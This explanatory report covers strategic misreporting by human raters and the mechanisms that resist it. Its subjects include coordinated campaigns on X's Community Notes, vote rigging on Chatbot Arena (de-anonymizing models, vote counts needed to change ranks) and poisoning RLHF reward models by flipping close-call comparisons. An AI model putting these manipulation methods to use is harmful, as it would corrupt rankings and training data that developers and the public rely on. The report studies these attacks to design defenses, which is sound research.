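Coordinated raters could suppress notes with one viewpoint and leave the rest alone. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every helpful note on the targeted side. When honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, a much smaller group, in some conditions as few as 5% of raters, could do nearly as much damage. Such a campaign could be detectable, because the share of targeted notes that the system published fell from around 20% to around 1%, but X would need a reliable way to tell which notes belonged to the targeted side.

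The system also made many mistakes when every rater was honest. In the main simulations, it typically left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test, where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The two tests differed in other ways, including how much the notes varied in quality, but the contrast suggests that the algorithm works better when everyone rates every note, as on a fixed panel, than when people choose what to rate.

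About 1.15 million users had rated notes on X by June 2025, so 12% would be about 138,000 people. Changing the result for a single note takes far fewer.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) measured this using real data from X. The algorithm infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so a group could control accounts that appear to disagree and have them agree on one note. The researchers simulated such campaigns on notes less than two weeks old, without affecting the live system. The ranges below depend on how far apart the accounts' apparent viewpoints could be.

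| Notes with a quality score below | Share that fewer than 10 extra ratings could lift past 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27–32% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7–10.7% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5–1% |
| −0.05 (notes rated "not helpful") | 0% |

A cross-camp rule therefore protects well against a large campaign from one side but much less well against a small campaign that imitates both sides. As with the other rules, the notes closest to the threshold are the easiest to push over it. Imitating both sides could also remove a note that X already displays.

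Selvam and colleagues also found that in rare cases a "not helpful" rating can *raise* a note's quality score. The algorithm is therefore not monotonic, and an honest critic could unknowingly help a bad note.

The study estimated that a campaign would cost about $30 per note, almost all of it for maintaining accounts. Raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would increase the cost but also delay good notes. X instead adopted a check called *population sample filtering*, which recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note.

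Anyone can still rate any note, but a campaign now also has to influence the ratings that X requests from something like a randomly chosen panel. If X asked 1% of eligible users to rate each note, a campaign would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence on the sample.

The figures in the table don't account for this check, X's other safeguards, such as searches for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, or ordinary users' reactions. Displaying a bad note attracts more ratings, which may push it back below the threshold. On the other hand, the researchers used an approximate method to find the smallest campaign, so an even smaller one might sometimes succeed. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X, which helps explain why the fix came so quickly.

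### Moving a chatbot up a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is an open channel in which developers of AI models have a particular commercial interest. Users of this public website enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names to prevent people from voting for a favorite. But in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify with over 95% accuracy which model had written an answer. They then used past votes to simulate how many dishonest votes it would take to change the rankings of leading models of 2024.

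| Change in a model's rank | Dishonest votes needed |
|---|---|
| From 4th to 5th | 163 |
| From 5th to 4th | 322 |
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 |

The model in fifth place had 47,703 votes, and a campaign of less than 7% as many could put it first. The model in fourth place had 19,307 votes, but the gap below it was so small that 163 more votes could push it down a place.

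*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that campaigns could be more efficient. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can slightly affect the rank of a third. In simulations that started from about 1.7 million real votes, a campaign that exploited this could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes.

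Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. While working with Huang and colleagues, its operators began adding logins and more tests to keep out automated voters. The operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings at the time. Min and colleagues tested several defenses of their own and concluded that the site still needed stronger ones.

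Limits on voting work better against some campaigns than others. A campaign that votes only when its chosen model appears has to wait for the site to select that model. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, and casting them required about 206,000 comparisons, or 66 per vote. A daily limit would slow such a campaign drastically. It would work less well against the method Min and colleagues studied, because that method can use almost every comparison.

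## What happens when strategic verdicts are used to train a model?

A false vote on Chatbot Arena changes a ranking, but when a developer trains a model on people's votes, a false vote can change how the model behaves in situations no voter has seen.

In RLHF, raters usually compare two outputs and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give every output a score that predicts these choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, a rater picks output A over output B with probability

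e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 2, it is 88%.

Finally, the developer trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model also scores outputs that nobody has compared, so a misreport about one cold night can affect how the AI heats the building on every similar night. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback from an ordinary user can alter a model for everyone.

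### Why comparing two outputs can still reward lies

Evaluators can have a reason to misreport even when each comparison has only two possible answers. The reward model combines many comparisons, so an answer about one pair of outputs can change the ranking of another pair.

Suppose five residents each compare every pair of three night temperatures. Three like 18 degrees best, then 20, then 16. The other two like 20 best, then 18, then 16.

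| Temperature | Comparisons won if everyone is honest | Comparisons won if two residents lie |
|---|---|---|
| 16 degrees | 0 | 2 |
| 18 degrees | 8 | 6 |
| 20 degrees | 7 | 7 |

When raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by how many comparisons they win. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that training on comparisons often amounts to using it. If everyone is honest, 18 degrees gets the highest score. Although nobody wants 16 degrees, the two residents who prefer 20 can falsely claim that 16 is better than 18, which lowers the score of 18 enough for 20 to win.

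### How one rater can mislead a training method

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who try to steer a model toward what they want. The value each rater places on an action is a weighted sum of the action's features, using that rater's own weights. The training method estimates these weights from the rater's comparisons.

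One of their examples can be applied to the heated building. Resident 1 cares only about warmth and resident 2 only about savings. The AI can choose a mild plan or a warm plan.

| | Mild plan | Warm plan |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to resident 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to resident 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total with honest reports | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if resident 1 pretends to dislike savings | 0.5 | 0.75 |

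A method that maximizes the total chooses the mild plan if both residents are honest. If resident 1 answers as though they dislike savings as much as they like warmth, the method chooses the warm plan, and resident 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Residents can still gain by lying when the method aims to help whoever benefits least. Suppose resident 2 instead gives warmth and savings a weight of one half each. The mild plan is then worth 0.5 to both residents, while the warm plan is worth only 0.375 to resident 2, so the method chooses the mild plan. But if resident 1 tells the same lie, the mild plan appears to be worth nothing to resident 1, and the method chooses the warm plan. Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like these to show that two existing methods, one for each aim, are not strategyproof.

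They also prove that a single strategic rater can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong interest in something nobody cares about. Suppose eight residents would each gain 10 from plan A, and a ninth would gain nothing. Plan B is worth 0.1 to the ninth resident and nothing to anyone else, and it also turns the thermostat's display blue. If the ninth resident's answers imply that a blue display is worth 81, plan B appears to beat plan A by 81.1 to 80. The residents then get a total benefit of 0.1 instead of 80.

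The damage depends on how strong a preference the method accepts. If no resident could appear to gain or lose more than 20 from either plan, one liar couldn't overcome a difference of 80.

### Why a fully strategyproof method can do so badly

Training methods that leave raters nothing to gain by lying can produce worse policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any such "strategyproof" method can, in the worst case, produce a policy with only 1/*k* of the benefit of the best one, however much data it uses.

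The proof turns an election into a training problem. Suppose nine raters each value their favorite action at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and every other action at almost 0. A training method that picks one action then works as a voting rule. If no rater can gain by lying, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the method either always picks the same rater's favorite action or only ever picks from the same two actions.

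If the method always follows one of the nine raters, it may choose an action worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the other eight, even when the rater's second choice is everyone else's favorite and has a total value of almost 9. If the method can choose only two actions, both may be nearly worthless to all nine raters.

Choosing an action by lottery doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the nine raters have nine different favorites but share a second choice. The shared choice is worth almost 9 in total, and each favorite is worth about 1. If many actions could have been the shared choice, a strategyproof lottery must give at least one of them only a tiny chance of winning, and in the worst case that action is the shared choice.

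When no action can make anyone worse off, following one randomly chosen rater reaches the 1/*k* limit. Each of the nine raters has a one-in-nine chance of getting their favorite action, so the expected total is at least a ninth of the highest possible total.

### Taking the median of each weight

The theorem allows raters to rank the available actions in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid its conclusion by restricting which policies are available, and then propose a method based on the median, which resists exaggeration because moving an extreme report further out doesn't change it. The method has five steps:

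1. For each rater, find the weights that best explain that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out which other weights are also plausible, given how few comparisons the rater has made.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy using whichever of these medians is least favorable to it.
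5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The fourth step prevents the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data say little about it.

The restriction is that the model must be able to adjust each feature through its full range without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if the median is negative. With an odd number of raters and perfect information about their weights, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

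Heating doesn't meet this condition, because warmer nights cost more. Suppose the AI must choose between one unit of warmth and one unit of savings, and three residents have these weights:

| Resident | Weight on warmth | Weight on savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |

With honest reports, the AI chooses warmth. If resident 1 pretends not to care about warmth at all, the median weight on warmth falls to 1 and the AI chooses savings, which resident 1 prefers. The scaled medians in Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment could be manipulated for a similar reason, since more money for one project meant less for another.

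Even when the condition holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can give a median the wrong sign. The bound on a liar's gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The bound grows with the square root of the number of features. The comparisons must also be informative about every policy the method might choose, because a liar could steer the model toward any of them. Ordinary training guarantees require good data only about the best policy.

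The bound on lost benefit has two parts. The first comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation errors, and it grows in proportion to the number of raters unless each rater makes more comparisons. Going from nine raters to 36 would halve the first part and quadruple the second. Each rater would have to make about 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

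The first part shrinks only if the median and the average converge in large groups, which requires opinions to be spread fairly evenly around the average. In the original heating case, a third of the residents lose 8 from a cold night and the rest gain 2. The average is a loss of 1.3, but the median is a gain of 2. A thousand buildings with the same mix of residents would have the same gap, and the method would keep choosing cold nights that do more harm than good.

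### Voting on direction alone

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set estimation errors aside and treat a model's future as a long series of queries, each a choice between two options. They prove that a method is strategyproof if it settles each query by a vote that counts only which option people prefer, and if an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it.

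The proof follows the one for quota rules. A person's total benefit is the sum of what they gain or lose on each query. On every query, an honest vote gives them the best chance of getting the option they prefer, so voting honestly also maximizes the total. A developer can't ask people about every future query, but can estimate each person's weights from past comparisons and use them to predict how that person would vote.

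A method that uses preference strengths isn't strategyproof, for the same reason that a stakes-weighted verdict isn't. Even if comparison forms have no question about strength, the reward model infers it from how consistently people choose. A resident who slightly prefers warmer nights, and would honestly pick them 60% of the time, can appear to have a strong preference by picking them every time. In the simplest case, with nine equally active raters, this makes the AI about 4 percentage points more likely to choose a warm night.

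This form of exaggeration is unusual because each individual answer names the option the resident really prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting by the pattern of a rater's answers instead of by single answers. They do this partly to avoid confusing manipulation with raters correcting their own random errors, although the two may look identical in practice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues then consider ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. They show that the trained model benefits each person as much, on average, as a system that answers each query by copying the choice of a randomly drawn rater. If raters are fully consistent and always pick the option they prefer, their answers reveal the direction of their preferences but not the strength, and pooled feedback is then strategyproof.

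Fully consistent residents gained by lying in the example of the three temperatures because the AI used the scores differently there. It chose one temperature and never had to decide between 16 and 18, so a lie about that pair did the liars no harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model later faces the same mix of choices as the raters did, and that it picks each option with a probability that depends on the scores instead of always taking the top one. Under those assumptions, a lie about 16 and 18 makes the AI more likely to choose 16 over 18 in future, which hurts the liar more than the lie helps them elsewhere.

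### What does ignoring strength cost?

If every rater has equal influence on every query, pooled feedback from consistent raters gives each person's preferences the same chance of deciding what the AI does. In the heating case, six of the nine residents approve of cold nights, so the AI would choose them two thirds of the time. Each cold night causes a net loss of 12. Never choosing cold nights would leave the residents better off by an average of 6 per night than tossing a coin each night, while following a random resident would leave them worse off by 2.

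Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen person can't guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible benefit over a coin toss. The worst cases arise when a few people feel strongly about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. The loss has no upper limit because it grows with the harm to those few people, while the votes stay the same.

They measured the loss on four sets of real choices. The "majority margin" is the average gap between the share of people who favor the more popular option and the share who favor the less popular one.

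| What people compared | Benefit lost by following a random person | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Outcomes of unavoidable car crashes | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses were larger when people disagreed more, but the figures don't isolate the loss from ignoring how strongly people feel. If everyone felt equally strongly and every query split people 80 to 20, a margin of 0.60, following a random person would still lose 40% of the benefit, because that person would be in the minority a fifth of the time. A majority vote on each query would lose nothing here and is also strategyproof, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test it on these data.

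The results also depend on how well a fixed list of features describes what people want. For the language model responses, the researchers reduced the difference between each pair to 15 features. If people care about something those features miss, the guarantees cover only an approximation of their preferences.

### Raters who have no settled opinion

Real raters are not fully consistent. Even in the kidney data, people changed their answer on 6.9% of the questions they saw again. If many odd verdicts come from people who haven't made up their minds, a method designed to stop deliberate misreporting may not address the main cause.

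Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't express a settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In one AI dataset, a rater who saw the same exchange three times scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had written "Hello" and the model had replied with a greeting and an offer of help. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference in 25 of them.

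Wording also had large effects. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of essentially the same request. Raters' scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher scores may be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also doesn't show that the filtered majority is right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering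 would produce better reward models.

Raters may not notice when a system records the opposite of what they chose. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to detect 91% of these swaps. People carefully trying to steer a model would probably have noticed more often.

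A rater's beliefs about the AI can also affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study of 259 people who compared videos of driving to help improve a self-driving car. Changing what participants believed about the car's abilities changed which videos they preferred. For example, a careful, honest rater might prefer that the car wait if they think it can't make a difficult turn safely.

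### Can strategy and noise be told apart?

The overall error rate isn't enough to distinguish a liar from a careless rater. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) estimate how attentive users are by having them compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while those who choose at random should pick it half the time.

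Their approach assumes that poor answers come from inattention. Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 80% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin for a third of the comparisons will pick it 70% of the time, and so will someone who deliberately reverses a sixth of their answers. In general, one deliberate reversal has the same effect on this rate as two coin tosses.

The topics of the odd answers can help distinguish carelessness from strategy. Careless errors should be scattered across topics, while the rival heating firm's employee would give odd answers mainly about heating, and always against the AI. But a sincere resident with an unusual view of heating would produce the same pattern. The results from Ghafouri and colleagues also show that unsettled opinions can lean in one direction without anybody intending it.

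Consistency is a poor test of honesty, because a liar with a goal has reason to give the same answer each time. If five of 100 raters are liars, and a developer removes the 40 least consistent raters but none of the liars, the liars' share rises from 5% to 8.3%. Filtering for consistency could therefore give liars more influence at the expense of honest raters who are unsure.

Evaluators can easily hide lies in close calls, because honest raters often contradict themselves there. False answers also do the most damage in these cases. Wu trained reward models on data with some answers reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. When Wu reversed 30% of the answers, targeting the closest calls flipped 40% of the same model's preferences, compared with 23% when targeting the clearest cases.

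### Do paid raters act strategically?

The closest direct evidence comes from the ultimatum game experiments by Treiman and colleagues, in which people who knew they were training an AI changed how they played. The players' motives are less clear. The researchers did not ask participants about their strategies, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a report from the researchers' university, WashU. Kool, one of the researchers, said participants may simply have followed their natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future.

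WashU reports that in an earlier experiment with 213 participants, people who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers even when doing so could not benefit them, which also suggests that personal gain was not the only motive. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* distinguishes two explanations: an intuitive response to social norms and a deliberate attempt to gain something. Only the deliberate attempt resembles the behavior strategyproof methods are meant to prevent.

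None of these studies shows paid raters misreporting their judgments to steer a model, though Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what raters who did so could achieve. A paid rater in a large pool also has little to gain from it. The dataset of language model responses included 2,387 people, so with equal weights each would have about 0.04% of the influence. Finishing quickly is a more obvious temptation. Unsettled opinions and inattention are therefore more likely than strategy to explain most odd verdicts from large pools of paid raters.

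Nine residents who train the heating system they must live with have much more reason to lie. A developer could look for strategic answers by telling a random half of the raters how their comparisons will affect the AI. Knowing this might make the informed raters less careless, but it shouldn't shift their careless errors toward their own interests. If informed residents with high bills choose colder nights than similar uninformed residents, strategy is a likely reason.

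## Which safeguards reduce misreporting, and what do they cost?

Strategic answers are hard to tell from careless ones, so an organizer may prefer to remove the incentive to answer strategically. Medians and externally set weights do this for some verdicts, and cross-camp rules weaken campaigns from one side. None of these gives residents a reason to state honestly how much a cold night hurt them, but requiring them to give up more to make larger claims might.

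### Charging people who change the verdict

Under the *pivotal mechanism*, residents state their stakes in money and the side with the larger total wins, as under the stakes-weighted rule. But anyone whose report changes the verdict must pay an amount equal to the net loss the change imposes on everyone else. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explains this idea, which the economist Edward Clarke published in 1971.

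To see why honest reporting is best, suppose the other residents' reports favor "bad" by a margin of *D*, and one resident has a true stake of *s* in "acceptable". This resident can either accept "bad" or pay *D* to change the verdict. Paying is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *D*, and an honest report changes the verdict in exactly those cases. A resident who overstates their stake may pay more than the change is worth to them, and one who understates it may leave the verdict unchanged when changing it was worth the payment.

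In the heating case, the three objectors each have a stake of 8 and the six approvers each have a stake of 2. The table shows what happens if some approvers claim a stake of 10.

| Approvers who claim 10 | Approvers' total against objectors' | Verdict | Each liar pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 to 24 | bad | – |
| 1 | 20 to 24 | bad | 0 |
| 2 | 28 to 24 | acceptable | 6 |
| 3 | 36 to 24 | acceptable | 0 |
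| 6 | 60 to 24 | acceptable | 0 |

With two liars, the approvers win 28 to 24. If either liar were removed, they would lose 18 to 24, so each liar pays 6 to protect a stake of 2. A single liar doesn't change the verdict and pays nothing, but the lie narrows the margin enough that each objector becomes pivotal and owes 4.

Approvers can defeat the mechanism by coordinating. If all six claim 10, none of them is pivotal and none of them pays. Three liars are enough, because the approvers would still win by 26 to 24 if any one liar's report were removed. None of the three gains by backing out, so this deal is more stable than the vote trades in which each trader does better by breaking a promise.

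A coordinated lie can still backfire if the other side does the same. Suppose the form has no maximum, all six approvers claim 10, and the three objectors respond by claiming 25 each. The objectors win by 75 to 60, but each is now pivotal and pays 10 to avoid a loss of 8.

In a laboratory test, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012), in *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, divided groups into subgroups whose interests sometimes conflicted. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude, but participants rarely colluded until they could communicate within their subgroup. In an earlier version of the study, Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011) also reported that this collusion grew stronger over time. The pivotal mechanism therefore suits strangers who judge an AI separately better than evaluators who can talk to each other.

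### Who bears the cost of the charges?

The charge can fall on the people harmed by the AI's behavior. Suppose cold nights do 30 worth of harm to one sick resident and save each of the other eight residents 2. The sick resident's 30 outweighs the others' total of 16, so the sick resident wins but has to pay 16 for changing the verdict. Under a veto, the sick resident could make the same objection without paying.

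If the other eight residents each saved 4, they would win by 32 to 30 and pay 2 each, but the sick resident would receive none of that money. Tideman and Tullock explain that compensating losers would encourage people who expect to lose to overstate their losses. They suggest limiting what people can vote on, for example by requiring reasonable compensation before a group can consider taking someone's property. A building could set a minimum bedroom temperature that no verdict can override.

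The pivotal mechanism charges for false objections but doesn't prevent them. If the rival heating firm's employee would gain 50 from a "bad" verdict and the other eight residents would each gain 2 from an "acceptable" one, the employee can report 50, pay 16 and get the "bad" verdict. The sick resident paid the same amount, because the mechanism measures how much a verdict is worth to someone but not why.

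The pivotal mechanism also measures how much people value an outcome by what they would pay for it. Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, objects that this gives wealthier voters disproportionate influence. A rich resident might pay 40 to avoid a slight chill, while a poor one can't afford 40 to avoid an illness. Pivato's remedy includes dividing a large population by wealth and treating the groups differently, which requires the organizer to know people's wealth.

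The money collected also has to go somewhere. If the residents shared it, they could gain by distorting their reports to increase each other's charges. If the landlord kept it, he would profit from close disputes. Tideman and Tullock would waste the money or give it to people who don't vote. They also suggest two communities could exchange what they collect. They think dividing it among the voters would do little harm in groups of more than about 100.

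In very large groups, the charges are close to zero. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if Americans had used the process to set the federal budget, the charges would have totaled about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person. But when one report is so unlikely to change the result, people have little reason to study the question or even fill in the form.

The mechanism lets an organizer safely consult more people. Listokin, in *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves “Pivotal Mechanism” as an Alternative to Voting for Organizational Control*, argues that it allows organizations to share control more widely, which helps when the people in charge have interests opposed to everyone else's. For example, a building whose AI runs noisy equipment at night could let neighbors report their losses too, without letting them win merely because there are more of them.

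### Limited budgets of votes

An organizer can avoid favoring the rich by giving everyone the same number of votes or credits. A resident who uses a large share of them on one cold night then has less influence over other decisions.

Quadratic voting makes each additional vote on the same question more expensive. Casting *v* votes costs *v*² credits in total, so the second vote costs 3 credits and the tenth costs 19. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces its development from earlier methods, including Clarke's.

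Charging *v*² credits for *v* votes is meant to make votes proportional to stakes. Suppose each vote raises the chance of a resident's preferred verdict by *p*, and the resident values that verdict at *s* credits. The expected net gain from casting *v* votes is *p* × *s* × *v* − *v*², which is largest when *v* = *p* × *s*/2. If *p* is the same for everyone, a resident with four times the stake casts four times as many votes.

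Suppose each resident has 100 credits for the whole winter. On one cold night, the three objectors cast eight votes each, using 64 credits apiece, and the six approvers cast two each, using 4 apiece. The objectors win 24 to 12. An approver would need the entire winter's budget to cast ten votes that night.

Quadratic voting isn't strategyproof, because residents also gain by saving credits for close decisions. It is especially vulnerable to people who open extra accounts under false names, because one person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes from one account but only 10 credits to cast one vote from each of ten accounts.

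Voters using their real names can also save credits by cooperating. Suppose one resident wants to cast eight votes on the heating and another wants to cast eight on the elevator. Separately, they would each spend 64 credits. If they both cast four votes on each question instead, the totals are the same, but each resident spends 32 credits.

*Storable votes*, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, are simpler. A resident gets one vote for each decision and can save it for later. Over five nights, each resident gets five votes. If the three objectors cast four votes each on the coldest night and the six approvers cast one each, the objectors win 12 to 6, but each objector has only one vote for the other four nights.

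The best way to use storable votes is hard to calculate because it depends on how everyone else will use theirs. In an experiment that Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey published in 2006, participants didn't follow the theoretically best strategies, but they cast more votes when they cared more. The overall benefit was still very close to what theory predicted, so a group can gain from the system without expert strategists.

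Casella and Luis Sanchez later tested both systems on samples of Californians, using four propositions prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Both systems sometimes let a minority with strong preferences win, and both produced a higher expected benefit than majority voting.

Budgets work badly against someone who cares about only one issue. The rival firm's employee may not care about the elevator or the laundry room, and so can use every vote on false objections to the heating, while a sincere resident who cares about all three has to divide the same budget among them. The landlord may also be able to exhaust residents' budgets if he controls which decisions they vote on and in what order.

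### Limiting how often people can claim a high stake

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 how to link many decisions so that people can't exaggerate every time. Their method requires each person's reports to match the frequencies the organizer expects. Suppose again that each resident has a one-in-three chance of a stake of 8 each night and otherwise has a stake of 2, so fixed weights don't help. The building can require each resident to claim a stake of 8 on exactly ten of the next 30 nights.

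A resident who claims 8 on a comfortable night has one fewer 8 left for a night of real suffering. So residents do best by being as honest as the limit allows. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those of fully honest reporting.

When there are few decisions, the limit itself forces some people to misreport. Over 30 nights, the number of bad nights will typically differ from ten by about 2.6, or 9% of the total. A resident who suffers on 13 nights has to understate three of them, while one who suffers on seven has to exaggerate on three others. Over 300 nights, the typical difference is about eight, or 3%.

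The method also depends on the organizer's estimate of how often people suffer. A resident who is ill all winter would run out of claims after ten nights, even if every claim were honest. A higher limit could allow for a known illness, but it would give residents a reason to exaggerate their medical needs.

Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm tested linked decisions in an experiment published in 2012. Nearly all participants exaggerated when they made separate decisions with changing partners. Linking the decisions achieved almost all of the possible benefit. This is encouraging for a heating system that residents judge every night, but it offers little help with rare accidents, because no one knows how often honest evaluators would report them.

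### Random panels

Prices and budgets mainly discourage exaggeration. An organizer can weaken a complaint campaign by choosing evaluators at random from a pool. Campaigners then can't gain influence simply by showing up, and their share of the evaluators chosen will, on average, match their share of the pool.

The table shows how often a campaign would win seats on a nine-person panel drawn from a large pool.

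| Campaign's share of the pool | Chance of at least five seats | Chance of at least one seat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 20% | 2% | 87% |
| 30% | 10% | 96% |

Random selection therefore protects majority rule but not a single-member veto, which becomes more vulnerable as the panel grows. With 25 seats, a campaign with 10% of the pool has a 93% chance of winning at least one.

A campaign can also change a majority verdict without winning five seats. Suppose 40% of honest residents in a district would object to an action. A nine-person panel drawn only from honest residents would condemn it 27% of the time. If campaigners who always object make up 10% of the pool, this rises to 40%. A panel of 101 would make fewer mistakes, but the campaign would still raise its chance of condemning the action from about 2% to about 21%.

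These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to serve. If campaigners always accept an invitation and others accept one time in five, a campaign with 10% of the pool will get about 36% of the seats on average. Its chance of winning a majority of nine seats rises from 0.1% to 18%. Paying panelists for their time, or making service compulsory as courts do for juries, would make the panel more representative of the pool. Fake accounts cause a similar problem if the organizer doesn't check who is in the pool.

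Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers draw on methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, which try to make a small group representative of the population. A district could, for example, reserve seats for people with medical conditions. Without reserved seats, random selection limits a sincere minority's influence as much as a campaign's. If 10% of residents suffer badly on cold nights, they too have only a 0.1% chance of holding a majority on the panel.

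A fresh panel for each action also makes deals harder. Evaluators can't promise to trade votes next month if they don't know whether they will be serving, and an evaluator who threatens to object unless the landlord pays has no chance to build a reputation for carrying out threats. The landlord could still bribe or frighten the panelists once he learns their names, so the organizer should keep the names secret until the panel has decided.

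### Paying for verdicts that fit other people's

Random selection doesn't make the selected people honest. An organizer who can't check a verdict against a known answer might reward evaluators whose verdicts fit those of their peers. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, does this by using one person's verdict to predict another's.

Suppose an action is equally likely to be bad or acceptable, and each of nine evaluators forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. If everyone else is honest, an evaluator's honest verdict matches that of a randomly chosen peer 58% of the time, and the opposite verdict matches 42% of the time. If the organizer pays a bonus of *m* for a match, lying reduces the expected payment by 0.16 × *m*.

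That loss has to outweigh what the evaluator could gain from the verdict. Suppose the rival firm's employee thinks the action was acceptable but would gain 1,000 from a "bad" verdict. Under majority rule, a false objection would change the verdict about 13.6% of the time, so it is worth 136 on average, and the bonus must be more than 850 to deter it. Since the building doesn't know who has an outside interest, it has to offer everyone the same bonus. It would expect to pay out about 4,400 per action to deter a lie that could gain one evaluator 1,000. Peer prediction is much cheaper when evaluators care little about the verdict and are only tempted to be careless.

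A simple bonus for agreement also penalizes unusual opinions. A parent with a newborn may object to cold nights but know that only a tenth of residents do. Approving will almost always earn the parent more than an honest objection, so the bonus encourages feigned approval.

Paying more for matches on rare verdicts can help. If a tenth of all verdicts are "bad", the organizer can pay nine times as much for a match on "bad" as for one on "acceptable". Objecting then earns more on average whenever an evaluator thinks a peer has more than a 10% chance of objecting. Someone who was badly chilled may well think so, because a cold bedroom suggests that other bedrooms were cold too. But if the parent's objection depends on a circumstance that no neighbor shares, it doesn't help predict what the neighbors will report, and the reward still can't make honest reporting more profitable.

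The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks evaluators to give their own verdict and predict how many others will give each one. The organizer doesn't need to know in advance how common each verdict is. Evaluators earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing a verdict that is more common than people predicted. Suppose residents on average predict that 20% will object, and 30% do. The score for each verdict is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so an objection scores log(30/20), or about 0.41, and an approval scores log(70/80), or about −0.13.

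The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An objector therefore expects more objections than an approver does, and so expects objections to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in large groups whose members start with the same beliefs and differ only in their own opinions.

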